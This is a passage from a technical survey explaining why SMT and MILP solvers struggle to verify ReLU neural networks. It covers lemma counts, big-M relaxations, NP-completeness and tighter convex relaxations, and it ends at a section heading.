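The networks were trained on sensor readings from an electric motor and had nine inputs and three outputs. The five layouts had either one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two hidden layers of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. Each layout came in ReLU, logistic and tanh versions. The queries were local, like those of 2012, and tested whether small changes to a given input could move an output by more than a set amount. Combining three sizes of input change (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) with two limits on the output change (0.1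 and 1) gave six queries per network, or 30 for each activation function.

| Solver | ReLU queries solved | Logistic queries solved | Tanh queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| cvc5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Z3 | 26 of 30 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices 2 | 26 of 30 | not supported | not supported |

Solving time could depend heavily on the activation function. For the network with 32 neurons and the smallest input change, MathSAT took 0.045 seconds to prove that no output could move by 1 in the ReLU version, and nearly 25 minutes in the logistic one. With 16 neurons and the largest input change, the times were much closer, at 4.6 and 6.1 seconds. But all seven of MathSAT's successes on logistic networks were proofs of the looser limit, and neither solver found a counterexample in a logistic or tanh network. On the ReLU networks,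 all four solvers found counterexamples for all 15 queries with the stricter limit.

Even without a piecewise-linear encoding, solvers with ten more years of development still struggled with logistic networks of a few dozen neurons. Some of the difficulty in 2012 therefore came from the sigmoids themselves, not only from how Pulina and Tacchella had divided them into pieces.

The ReLU results also show that the number of neurons is a poor guide to a query's difficulty. On the 64-neuron network, MathSAT proved the looser limit in 0.07 seconds when the inputs could change by 0.001. When they could change by 0.1, MathSAT took 48 minutes to prove the same limit, and Z3 and Yices 2 ran out of time. Both queries had the same 64 two-way choices and differed only in the size of the input region.

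## Case splitting on activations

Two theory lemmas were enough for the two-neuron network because each mentioned only one neuron's phase. An SMT solver's progress on a larger network depends on whether its lemmas can stay that short, which is impossible on the ten-block network.

### A million lemmas for ten blocks

The ten-block query is to determine whether y, the sum of 20 ReLU outputs, can reach 35, when its true maximum is 20. Suppose a DPLL(T) solver receives the if-then-else encoding, and its SAT solver sets one neuron after another to active. After 19 choices, nine blocks are complete and contribute at most 2 each. The first neuron of the tenth block can add another 2, for a total of 20. But nothing limits the last neuron's output yet, so simplex can set it to 15, which brings y to 35. The theory solver therefore accepts the choices so far.

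Simplex finds a contradiction only once the SAT solver has picked the twentieth phase, and the explanation has to include all 20 neurons. If it left one out, the lemma would mean that the query has no solution even when that neuron's output can take any value, which is false. A lemma with all 20 phases rules out only one pattern. The SAT solver then makes the last neuron inactive, which leads to another contradiction and another 20-phase lemma. The solver can combine the two lemmas into one clause about the other 19 neurons, but only after learning both.

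Every pattern therefore needs its own lemma, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Neither the order of the choices nor the threshold changes this number, so a solver would need just as many lemmas to show that y can't reach 1,000. At a thousand lemmas per second, ten blocks would take about 17 minutes, fifteen blocks 12 days and twenty blocks 35 years.

The two-neuron network avoids this problem because its second neuron's output is subtracted. The proof needs only the fact that this output is never negative, which holds in either phase. In the ten-block network every output is added, so the proof needs an upper bound on each one.

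*A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) proves a general theorem of this kind. It applies to sets of true/false assignments that satisfy the formula's logical structure, where each assignment contains exactly one minimal arithmetic contradiction. If no assignment contains another's contradiction, any proof needs at least one lemma per assignment. The 1,048,576 patterns in the ten-block query form such a set, provided the fixed limits on the inputs count as background facts.

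They also checked their theory against real solvers, though not on neural networks. In their test problem, N program threads each read a shared counter and write back the value plus one, and the solver has to prove that the counter never exceeds N. Their theorem implies that the proof needs at least N! lemmas (362,880 for nine threads). They ran Boolector, CVC4, Yices and Z3 on problems with three to nine threads, and in every run that finished within an hour, the solver reported more than N! conflicts. The same lower bound applied to both encodings they tried, even though one had 1,604 expressions with nine threads and the other had 4,085.

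The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Katz and colleagues write that they and others saw the 2ⁿ worst case in practice with disjunctive encodings, but they compared solvers by running time, not by number of lemmas.

### What the count assumes

The argument makes two assumptions. Nobody has added bounds on the neurons' outputs to the formula, and the lemmas use only the formula's own atoms, which are the basic inequalities already in it. Relaxing either assumption makes the query easy:

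| What the solver has to work with | Lemmas needed for the ten-block query |
|---|---|
| The if-then-else encoding | at least 1,048,576 |
| The same, plus h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for every neuron | at least 1,048,576 |
| The same, plus h ≤ 2 for every neuron | at most 27 |
| The if-then-else encoding, plus a new atom g ≤ 2 for every block | at most 41 |

Moving the lower bounds outside the disjunction, which looked like an improvement to the encoding, achieves nothing here because the proof needs upper limits.

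Even crude upper limits help. If h ≤ 2 holds for every neuron, a block with undecided phases contributes at most 4. It contributes at most 2 if either neuron is inactive or if both are active. Three blocks with this lower limit are enough to bring the total below 35, since 7 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 34. Each of the three blocks has three cases, so 3³ = 27 lemmas cover all the combinations.

The last row shows how a person would solve the problem. A solver that can use the statement "g is at most 2" checks it against the four patterns of each block, which takes 40 cases for ten blocks. In one more check, it adds the ten limits and finds that their total, 20, is less than 35. The solver needs 40 cases instead of a million because it records a limit for each block before moving on to the next.

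Hadarean and colleagues leave two features of real solvers out of their model. One is theory propagation, which wouldn't reduce the count, because the reason for each propagated fact is a valid clause over the same atoms. The other is splitting on demand, which lets the theory solver send new case splits to the SAT solver. These splits may introduce new atoms, so the count no longer applies. Preprocessing can also add bounds before the search starts. The count of a million lemmas therefore applies to plain DPLL(T) with a plain encoding, and a particular solver may need fewer.

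### The diamond formulas

Solver developers knew about this weakness before anyone encoded a ReLU network. Their standard illustration is a family of "diamond" formulas, which Monniaux presents as a chain of n stages. In each stage, a traveller takes one of two routes to the next point. One route has a first leg of at most 2 hours and a second of at most 3, and the other reverses these limits. The solver must determine whether the whole journey can take more than 5n hours.

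It can't, since each stage takes at most 5 hours by either route. But each contradiction has to include a route for every stage, because a stage without a chosen route has no time limit. There are 2ⁿ combinations of routes, and the solver has to block them one by one. Monniaux concludes that any pure DPLL(T) solver needs exponential time on these formulas, whatever its heuristics. The ten-block network has the same structure, but with four options per stage instead of two.

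*Accelerating lemma learning using joins* (Bjørner, de Moura and Dutertre, 2008) traces the problem to most SMT solvers using only the literals (atoms and their negations) of the given formula. In one of its examples, a short program sets the first entry of an array to 0, then sets each of n other entries to 0 or 1, depending on some condition. Proving that the first entry is still 0 should be trivial, because nothing has changed it, but without new literals the proof takes time proportional to 2ⁿ.

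Their remedy, the join, explores both sides of a choice briefly and keeps whatever holds on both. If one side implies x > 5 and the other implies x > 4, then x > 4 holds on both, and the solver can add it to the formula. On the ten-block network, a join over one neuron's phases gives h = z ≤ 2 on the active side and h = 0 on the inactive side, so the solver keeps h ≤ 2. Twenty such joins take 40 cases in total and provide the upper limits in the third row of the table. 27 lemmas then finish the proof.

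Another remedy is to let the solver assign values to the real variables during the search, not just to the atoms. Monniaux illustrates this approach, called MCSAT, with a traveller who starts at time 0 and has to finish a chain of three stages at time 16 or later. When the solver can't find a suitable value for a variable, it learns a new inequality that explains why. Here, both routes through the last stage require the traveller to reach that stage at time 11 or later. By the same reasoning, the traveller must reach the middle stage at time 6 or later and start at time 1 or later, which contradicts the start at time 0. The solver explores each route of each stage only once, so the work grows linearly with the number of stages.

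However, a solver that can keep creating new atoms may never finish its search, and it has to delete old ones to save memory. One general method solves diamonds in polynomial time, but Bjørner and colleagues describe it as very slow in practice. In 2015 Hadarean and colleagues still called the inefficiency an open problem.

Users had the simpler option of computing some bounds beforehand and adding them to the formula. According to Monniaux, researchers calculating worst-case running times of programs did this for diamond-like formulas. The extra bounds followed from the original constraints, so they left the set of solutions unchanged but made the formulas considerably easier to solve. People encoding neural networks could have done the same. The million lemmas therefore result from both a limitation of the solvers and an encoding that exposed it.

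### Patterns that no input produces

The ten-block network is unusual in that every pattern occurs for some input. The SAT solver chooses phases as if they were independent, but in most networks they aren't, and many combinations occur for no input.

For a first layer, geometry gives an exact limit. A neuron changes phase where its pre-activation is zero, and with two inputs this happens along a straight line. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, so three neurons on two inputs can't show all eight patterns. With n neurons and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). For 50 neurons on five inputs, the size of the first hidden layer in the aircraft networks of 2017, this comes to:

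1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

The SAT solver, however, can choose from 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) patterns, of which only about one in 475 million occurs. The ten-block network, by contrast, has as many inputs as neurons, so the formula allows all 2²⁰ patterns.

The solver also has to refute every empty pattern, either with a linear program or with a lemma from an earlier refutation. In a first layer, these lemmas are short. Monniaux notes that a contradiction found by simplex in d dimensions involves at most d + 1 inequalities. With five inputs, a lemma needs the phases of at most six neurons, so it rules out at least 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁰ patterns. If the 50 neurons are in general position (no special alignments), each group of six has exactly one impossible combination of phases. There are 15,890,700 such groups, so one lemma per group is enough to exclude every empty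 pattern.

The occupied regions can be harder to rule out. If the network's output is a weighted sum of all 50 neurons, and the formula has no bounds on their outputs, each region needs its own lemma for the same reason as in the ten-block network. That means up to 2,369,936 more lemmas.

Empty patterns are also harder to rule out in deeper layers. The pre-activation of a second-layer neuron depends on the first layer's outputs, which are unbounded in the plain encoding until the SAT solver chooses their phases. An explanation that refutes one phase of a second-layer neuron therefore has to include the phases of all the first-layer neurons that feed into it. In a fully connected network with 50 neurons per layer, such a lemma involves 51 neurons. The number of possible regions also multiplies with depth, because each layer can divide every existing region again. A network with five inputs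 and six layers of 50 neurons has at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

These maximum counts are poor predictors of a solver's running time. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in initial experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for its solver than networks with a few wide ones. It gives no figures, so the strength of the effect is unclear. The maximum counts would predict the opposite, since a single layer of 300 neurons on five inputs has at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, far fewer than six layers of 50 can have. Trained networks may also have far fewer regions than the maximum.

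The size of the input region also affects solving time, as MathSAT's results on the 64-neuron ReLU network showed. A small region crosses few of the boundaries where neurons change phase, so the input limits fix most phases, and theory propagation can detect this without guessing.

When one neuron's phase settles another's, the order of the splits starts to matter. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with two neurons whose pre-activations are 2·x1 and x1 − x2, where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The output is the second neuron's output minus the first's, and the query asks whether it can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier starts by making the first neuron inactive, x1 can't be positive, so the second neuron must be inactive too. The output is then 0, and the verifier can discard this half of the search without another split. If it starts by making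 the second neuron inactive instead, it learns only that x1 ≤ x2, and has to split again. (Swisa and Katz say the same happens when the second neuron is active, but then x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, so the first neuron must be active as well.)

They trained a program to choose the next split in Marabou, an SMT-based verifier designed for neural networks. On the aircraft networks, this reduced the average verification time by 6% to 56%, depending on the test and which of Marabou's existing rules they compared it with. A better splitting order can therefore save a good deal of work on real networks, but it wouldn't help plain DPLL(T) on the ten-block query, where every contradiction needs all 20 phases in any order.

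### What NP-completeness explains

A common explanation for the failures is that the problem itself is hard. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. They show hardness by turning any 3-SAT problem into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The construction has four steps:

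1. Give the network one input x per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Replace each negated variable with 1 − x.
3. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, compute c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).
4. Add up the values of c and require the sum to equal the number of clauses.

If all three entries of a clause are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and c = 0. If at least one entry is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and c = 1. The sum therefore reaches the number of clauses only when every clause is satisfied, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether the sum can reach that number could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

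Network inputs are real numbers, though, and fractions break the construction. If every input is ½, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so even an unsatisfiable list of clauses passes. Katz and colleagues try to keep each input x within ε of 0 or 1, where ε is a very small number, by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint excludes no value between 0 and 1. At x = ½, for example, both terms are 0, which is in the permitted range. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½ would fix this, because between 0 and 1 that is true only at the two ends.

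The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every "satisfiable" answer, and Katz and colleagues propose the input values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, object that guessing real numbers isn't a workable procedure without a limit on how long their representations can be. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the missing limit directly. The activation pattern can also serve as the certificate, since it takes one bit per neuron and leaves only a linear program to solve.

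Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, for simple specifications and under minimal requirements on the weights and biases. Its theoretical hardness therefore does not depend on depth.

The problem's NP-completeness doesn't explain why general-purpose solvers did worse than specialised ones, because every complete verifier faces the same worst case. Reluplex may also have to split on every neuron, yet Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs.

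A worst-case result is also weak evidence of how hard a particular query is. The ten-block query is easy enough for a person to answer in a few lines, yet plain DPLL(T) needs a million lemmas for it. The difficulty comes entirely from the procedure and the encoding. Swisa and Katz blame NP-completeness for most of the gap between the networks that verifiers can handle and those in practical use. That claim is more defensible because it concerns all verifiers together, but their own results show how much can change while the complexity class stays the same.

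Until recently there was a stronger version of the argument. NP-completeness alone doesn't imply exponential time, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. The construction above needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis also implied that every complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks.

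The exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, which was formalised in the proof language Lean 4. OpenAI announced a separate refutation the same month. Neither result has had any practical effect on solvers so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

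The refutation removes one reason to believe that ReLU verification needs exponential time. It doesn't show that verification can be done faster, because a better algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a better one for networks with real-valued inputs. The lemma count for the ten-block query still holds, because it counts the steps of one procedure on one formula and doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

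### Ways to avoid the splits

Some researchers working at the same time avoided case splitting altogether and accepted weaker guarantees in return.

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) looked for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. According to Katz and colleagues, Bastani's group searched only a neighbourhood of a given input small enough for every ReLU to keep its phase. The network is linear there, so a single linear program can search the whole neighbourhood. But the result covers only an approximation of the property, because a counterexample may lie just beyond the point where some neuron changes phase. Katz and colleagues add that it is unclear how the method should handle an input that lies exactly on such a boundary.

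In the ten-block network, for example, suppose the starting input has x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0 in every block. All 20 neurons are then inactive, and y is 0 throughout the surrounding linear region. A single linear program would correctly find a maximum of 0 there, but the region makes up only about a millionth of the input space, and y reaches 20 elsewhere.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the continuous input region with a finite set of points. Their tool, DLV, uses the SMT solver Z3 to search layer by layer for a misclassified image, applying small changes, or "manipulations", one after another. They ran it on image classifiers much larger than any network in the SMT benchmarks, including networks for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They note that even a small digit classifier can have 21,632 neurons in its first layer. The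 method doesn't depend on a particular activation function.

DLV is guaranteed to find any misclassification that exists within the chosen region and manipulations, but only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no smaller step would reveal a change of class that the chosen step jumps over. The condition is necessary because a network can misclassify a point that lies between two correctly classified ones. For example, max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but 0.1 at x = 0.5. Katz and colleagues likewise object that when the search finds nothing, the conclusion depends on assuming that the finite set of points represents the continuous region correctly.

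Huang and colleagues justify the finite set by pointing out that digital images have only 256 levels per colour channel. This argument is good at the input layer, where values between two levels never occur, but weaker in the hidden layers, where values are not limited to 256 levels.

The number of discretised points also grows exponentially, but with the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons. With only three values per input (−1, 0 and 1), the 20 inputs of the ten-block network give 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) points, over 3,000 times the number of activation patterns. Huang and colleagues themselves call exhaustive exploration in unit steps impractical.

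## Loose bounds and weak relaxations

A MILP solver branches on the same phases as an SMT solver, so it too could have to check a million patterns on the ten-block network. Whether it does depends on the LP relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the output across all patterns still open at a subproblem. If that bound is below the query's threshold, the solver discards all those patterns at once. Otherwise it has to branch again, even if the actual output stays well below the threshold for every pattern.

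The margin is the distance from the true maximum up to the threshold, and the relaxation gap is the distance from the true maximum up to the LP bound. When the property holds, the solver can prune a subproblem only if the gap is smaller than the margin. The network and the property determine the margin, so changing the encoding doesn't affect it. The gap depends largely on the limits l and u that the encoding gives for each neuron's pre-activation. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, write that the efficiency of the formulation "hinges on the tightness" of these limits.

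### The triangle

In the big-M encoding, two inequalities limit a neuron's output from above: h ≤ u·b and h ≤ z − l·(1 − b). For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, so raising b loosens the first limit and tightens the second. If b may take any value from 0 to 1, the largest possible h is where the two limits meet:

u·b = z − l·(1 − b), which gives b = (z − l)/(u − l)

Putting this value of b into the first inequality gives the relaxed upper limit:

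h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Ehlers proposed the same inequality without a switch in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. On a graph of h against z, it forms the upper edge of the triangle described earlier, whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the relaxation wrongly allows every other point in the triangle.

The error is largest at z = 0, where h should be 0 but can be as high as −u·l/(u − l). If the encoding uses one constant M for both limits, with u = M and l = −M, the inequality becomes h ≤ (z + M)/2 and the largest error is M/2. The triangle stays thin if either limit is close to 0. With u = 2 and l = −0.1, for example, the error at z = 0 is less than 0.1.

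### The ten-block query with a small and a large M

In each block of the example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Adding the relaxed limits of the two neurons gives:

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + M)/2 + (z2 + M)/2 = x1 + M

Since x1 is at most 1, each block contributes at most M + 1, so the bound on y before any branching (the root bound) is 10(M + 1).

With M = 2, the root bound is 30. The query is whether y can reach 35, so the solver refutes it with a single linear program and never branches. The root bound is above the true maximum of 20, but it is below the interval bound of 40 because the LP rules out z1 and z2 both being 2. An SMT solver can use the same inequalities. If the formula includes them, simplex finds the contradiction before the SAT solver chooses any phase, whereas the plain if-then-else encoding requires over a million lemmas.

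With M = 1,000, the root bound is 10,010, far worse than the 40 from simple interval arithmetic. After the solver has fixed 19 of the 20 switches, the relaxation still lets the last neuron's output reach at least (−2 + 1,000)/2 = 499, because its pre-activation is at least −2. No other neuron can contribute a negative amount, so the bound stays above 35 until the solver has fixed all 20 switches. It therefore has to visit all 2²⁰ leaves of the search tree and, counting the subproblems above them, solve 2,097,151 linear programs.

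| M | Root bound on y | Leaves needed to refute y ≥ 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | more than 1 |
| 68 | 690 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,000 | 10,010 | 1,048,576 |

Even a moderate M can cause this problem. The root proof already fails at M = 2.5, where 10(M + 1) reaches 35. At M = 68 and above, a single undecided neuron can reach 35 even when all the others are inactive, so the solver has to visit every leaf. M = 100, which Bosman and colleagues used when they had no upper bound, would be as bad here as M = 1,000.

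Even the best possible M leaves a gap of 10, which matters when the query's margin is smaller than that. If the query asked whether y can reach 25, the root bound of 30 would not rule it out. To lower a block's bound from 3 to 2, the solver needs three cases: one neuron inactive, or that neuron active with the other in either phase. It has to split six blocks this way to bring the total bound below 25 (4 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 24), so the tree has 3⁶ = 729 leaves. For a threshold of 20.5, it has to split all ten blocks, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves.

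### What presolve can repair

These counts apply to plain branch-and-bound. A commercial solver would probably handle the ten-block query easily even with M = 1,000, because its presolve phase can use the input limits to bound z1 and z2 between −2 and 2, then replace 1,000 with 2 in every big-M constraint. It might also exploit the symmetry between the ten identical blocks. A careless choice of M therefore probably doesn't explain a timeout on a one-layer network.

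Presolve is less effective on deeper networks. It typically derives each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer and ignores how those values depend on each other, so the ranges widen with depth. For example, a second-layer neuron that adds h1 and h2 gets an upper limit of 4, although the sum never exceeds 2. Computing tighter limits requires solving additional optimisation problems. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) studies when this extra computation is worthwhile.

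The tightness of M depends on its size relative to the neuron's true range, so a small M can still be loose. Plate and colleagues reduce the constants by rescaling a trained network. They multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which leaves the network's output unchanged. In a ten-layer example, this lowered the hidden layers' constants about as much as tightening them with linear programming did, but the bounds on the network's output stayed the same. Rescaling alone can't tighten the relaxation, because z, l and u all shrink by the same factor and the next layer's weights undo the change.

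### Leaks and uninformative switches

A huge M causes two other problems, one of which comes from rounding. MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and usually treat a switch as a whole number if it is within about 0.00001 of one. A switch at 0.00001 therefore counts as 0, but if M is 1,000,000, the constraint h ≤ M·b still allows an output of 10 from a neuron that should be inactive. Four such neurons would bring y to 40 in the ten-block network, and the solver could report a counterexample to a true property. With M = 1,000, each neuron could output at most 0.01, which is harmless here but could matter if the margin were very small.

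The leak only adds solutions, so it causes false alarms, not false proofs, but a false alarm still leaves the query unanswered.

Loose bounds also make the fractional solutions little help in deciding where to branch. At the relaxed maximum, each switch equals (z + M)/(2M). With M = 1,000, every switch in the root solution of the ten-block query lies between 0.5 and 0.501, whatever the neuron's pre-activation. A rule that branches on the switch closest to one half can barely distinguish between them. A rule that estimates how far each split will lower the bound does no better, because fixing any of the switches lowers it by about 500.

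With M = 2, the switches better indicate which neurons the relaxation gets wrong. One root solution has x1 = x2 = 1 in a block. The first neuron's switch is then exactly 1 and its output is correct, while the second neuron's switch is 0.5 and its output is 1 instead of 0. Branching order doesn't change the number of leaves in the M = 1,000 case, which is a million either way, but in a trained network some neurons affect the output much more than others, and a solver that can't identify them will waste many splits.

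### Stable neurons

If the bounds fix a neuron's phase, the neuron is stable and needs no switch, so its triangle disappears. Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that the relaxation is exact for stable neurons and introduces error only for unstable ones. Tightening the bounds therefore shrinks the remaining triangles and also removes some switches.

If the ten-block query covers only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both pre-activations in each block lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so all 20 neurons are stably active. No switches are needed, each block outputs exactly 2·x1, and one linear program gives the true maximum.

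With M = 1,000, the encoding would still have 20 switches, but the search would be short. Setting any switch to 0 requires z ≤ 0, which immediately contradicts z ≥ 0.25, so the tree has only 21 leaves. In a deeper layer, the solver may be unable to determine a neuron's range until it has fixed many earlier phases. It can then repeatedly prove the same neuron stable in different parts of the tree.

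The number of stable neurons can vary widely between networks of the same size. Anderson and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs each, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty on large weights, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. On average, 27.8% of the ReLUs were provably stable from the bounds in the ordinary network and 73.1% in the penalised one, leaving about 500 and 186 switches. With the standard big-M encoding and a 30-minute limit, the MILP solver Gurobi solved 21 of 100 queries on the ordinary network and 70 of 100 on the penalised one, which was also slightly more accurate (98.0% against 97.2%). But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stable neurons, because smaller weights also narrow the triangles of the unstable ones.

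*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* adds three penalties to the training objective, each on a quantity that makes a MILP hard to solve: the total width of the neurons' bounds, the number of unstable neurons, and the relaxation gap at the training points. The test problems involved minimizing the output of networks with two inputs and up to five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A 2026 version of Gurobi consistently exceeded its 30-minute limit on the deepest networks trained without the penalties, which had just 125 neurons. The penalties reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude.

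Strong penalties on bound width made the networks less accurate, but a mild one reduced average test error. Finding an exact minimum is harder than most verification queries because it leaves no margin for the relaxation gap. Still, the timeouts show that loose bounds can make even a small network too hard for a modern solver, and that some of the looseness comes from how people train networks rather than from the solver or the encoding. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that exact MILP verification is fast for networks trained with an LP-based method but much slower for normally trained ones.

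### Tighter relaxations of one neuron

The triangle relaxation uses only the pre-activation variable z, but a tighter relaxation can also use the bounds on the inputs that make up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) calls pre-activation variables a "devil in disguise" because a relaxation based on them doesn't account for the individual inputs.

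In the ten-block network, the tightest convex relaxation of the first neuron replaces the triangle's upper edge with two inequalities, h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2. For the second neuron they are h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding one from each pair gives:

h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2

The root bound falls from 30 to the true maximum of 20, so the solver can refute any threshold above 20 without branching. With the triangle relaxation, refuting a threshold of 20.5 takes 59,049 leaves.

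The difficulty is the number of inequalities. Anderson and colleagues' formulation has one for every subset of a neuron's inputs. That makes four for a neuron with two inputs, but 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) for a neuron with 50. Nobody can write all of these down, so the solver adds them only when it needs them:

1. It solves the LP relaxation with the ordinary big-M constraints.
2. For each neuron, it finds the inequality that the current solution violates most. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs, because it can decide separately for each input whether to include it in the subset.
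3. It adds the violated inequalities and solves the linear program again.

With M = 2 at the start, the ten-block query needs two rounds of added inequalities. If the first solution has x1 = x2 = 1 in every block, then h2 = 1, which violates h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding that inequality for each block moves the solution to x2 = −1, where h1 = 1 violates h1 ≤ 1 + x2. After the second round, the solver has added 20 inequalities and the bound is 20.

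The extended formulation is equally tight for each neuron but uses extra variables instead of extra inequalities. It splits each neuron's inputs into a part for the active case and a part for the inactive case, so every neuron needs its own copy of the previous layer. For a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this increases the number of continuous variables from 305 to 13,055.

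Anderson and colleagues compared these options on both of their digit classifiers, using 100 queries for each and a limit of 1,800 seconds per query. The times below are shifted geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values.

| Formulation given to Gurobi | Ordinary network | Network with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, all cutting planes off | 1,800 seconds | 1,646 seconds |
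| Big-M, Gurobi's own cutting planes | 1,233 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Extended | 890 seconds | 1,120 seconds |
| Big-M plus the new inequalities | 174 seconds | 9 seconds |

The new inequalities made Gurobi about 7 times faster on the ordinary network and 47 times faster on the other, compared with its default settings. The real speed-up on the ordinary network was probably larger, since Gurobi ran out of time on 79 of the 100 queries with the default settings. This is good evidence that weak relaxations were a major cause of the timeouts, because every row used the same solver, networks and switches, and only the constraints used to tighten the relaxation differed. With no cutting planes, Gurobi failed on every query for the ordinary network.

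The results for the extended formulation were mixed. Plate and colleagues conclude that it did not significantly improve on big-M, which is fair for the penalised network, where it was much slower. On the ordinary network, it timed out on only 19 queries, compared with 79 for big-M. Other researchers have since proposed intermediate formulations that give up some tightness for a smaller model. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* attributes big-M's continued popularity to its simplicity.

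### What no single-neuron relaxation can capture

Relaxing each neuron as tightly as possible does not guarantee the tightest relaxation of the network. Consider the two-neuron network with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and output y = h1 − h2, which always equals x. Because each neuron has only one input, the triangle is its tightest convex relaxation. For x between −1 and 1, the triangle gives the upper bounds h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. At x = 0, these bounds allow h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, so y can exceed x by 0.5 in the relaxation. The solver therefore can't refute the query y ≥ x + 0.4 at the root, even though the network can never satisfy it.

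The relaxation is missing the linear equation h1 − h2 = x. No method that relaxes the neurons one at a time can find this equation, because it involves both. A joint relaxation of the pair would include it and close the gap completely.

Salman and colleagues measured how much such gaps matter in larger networks. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, they solved the LP relaxation of various image classifiers, using the triangle at every unstable neuron. The smallest pixel change at which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the relaxation could prove harmless. Attacks can miss smaller harmful changes, so the relaxation may not account for the whole difference, but it also left a substantial gap in a separate comparison with exact MILP results. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

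Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcame that barrier by accounting for each neuron's inputs. Their fastest method verified more images than the best possible triangle-based method, but it still relaxes one neuron at a time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the barrier to relaxations that treat several neurons together. The tightest relaxation of a whole network would leave no gap, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that producing it is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

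A complete verifier therefore has to branch on whatever its relaxation leaves unresolved, which may be little. In the two-neuron query, splitting on the first neuron is enough, because the relaxation then implies y ≤ x in both phases.

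## Bound propagation and the cart-pole controller

A ReLU encoding needs limits l and u for each neuron, and interval propagation finds them with the least computation. It passes the input ranges through the network one operation at a time to get a range for every neuron. MILP solvers do this in presolve, and the SMT solver iSAT3 relies on it instead of simplex. In 2015 Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 to check their pole-balancing network, but with a plain encoding the solver completed only three time steps before running out of time.

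### How ranges widen with depth

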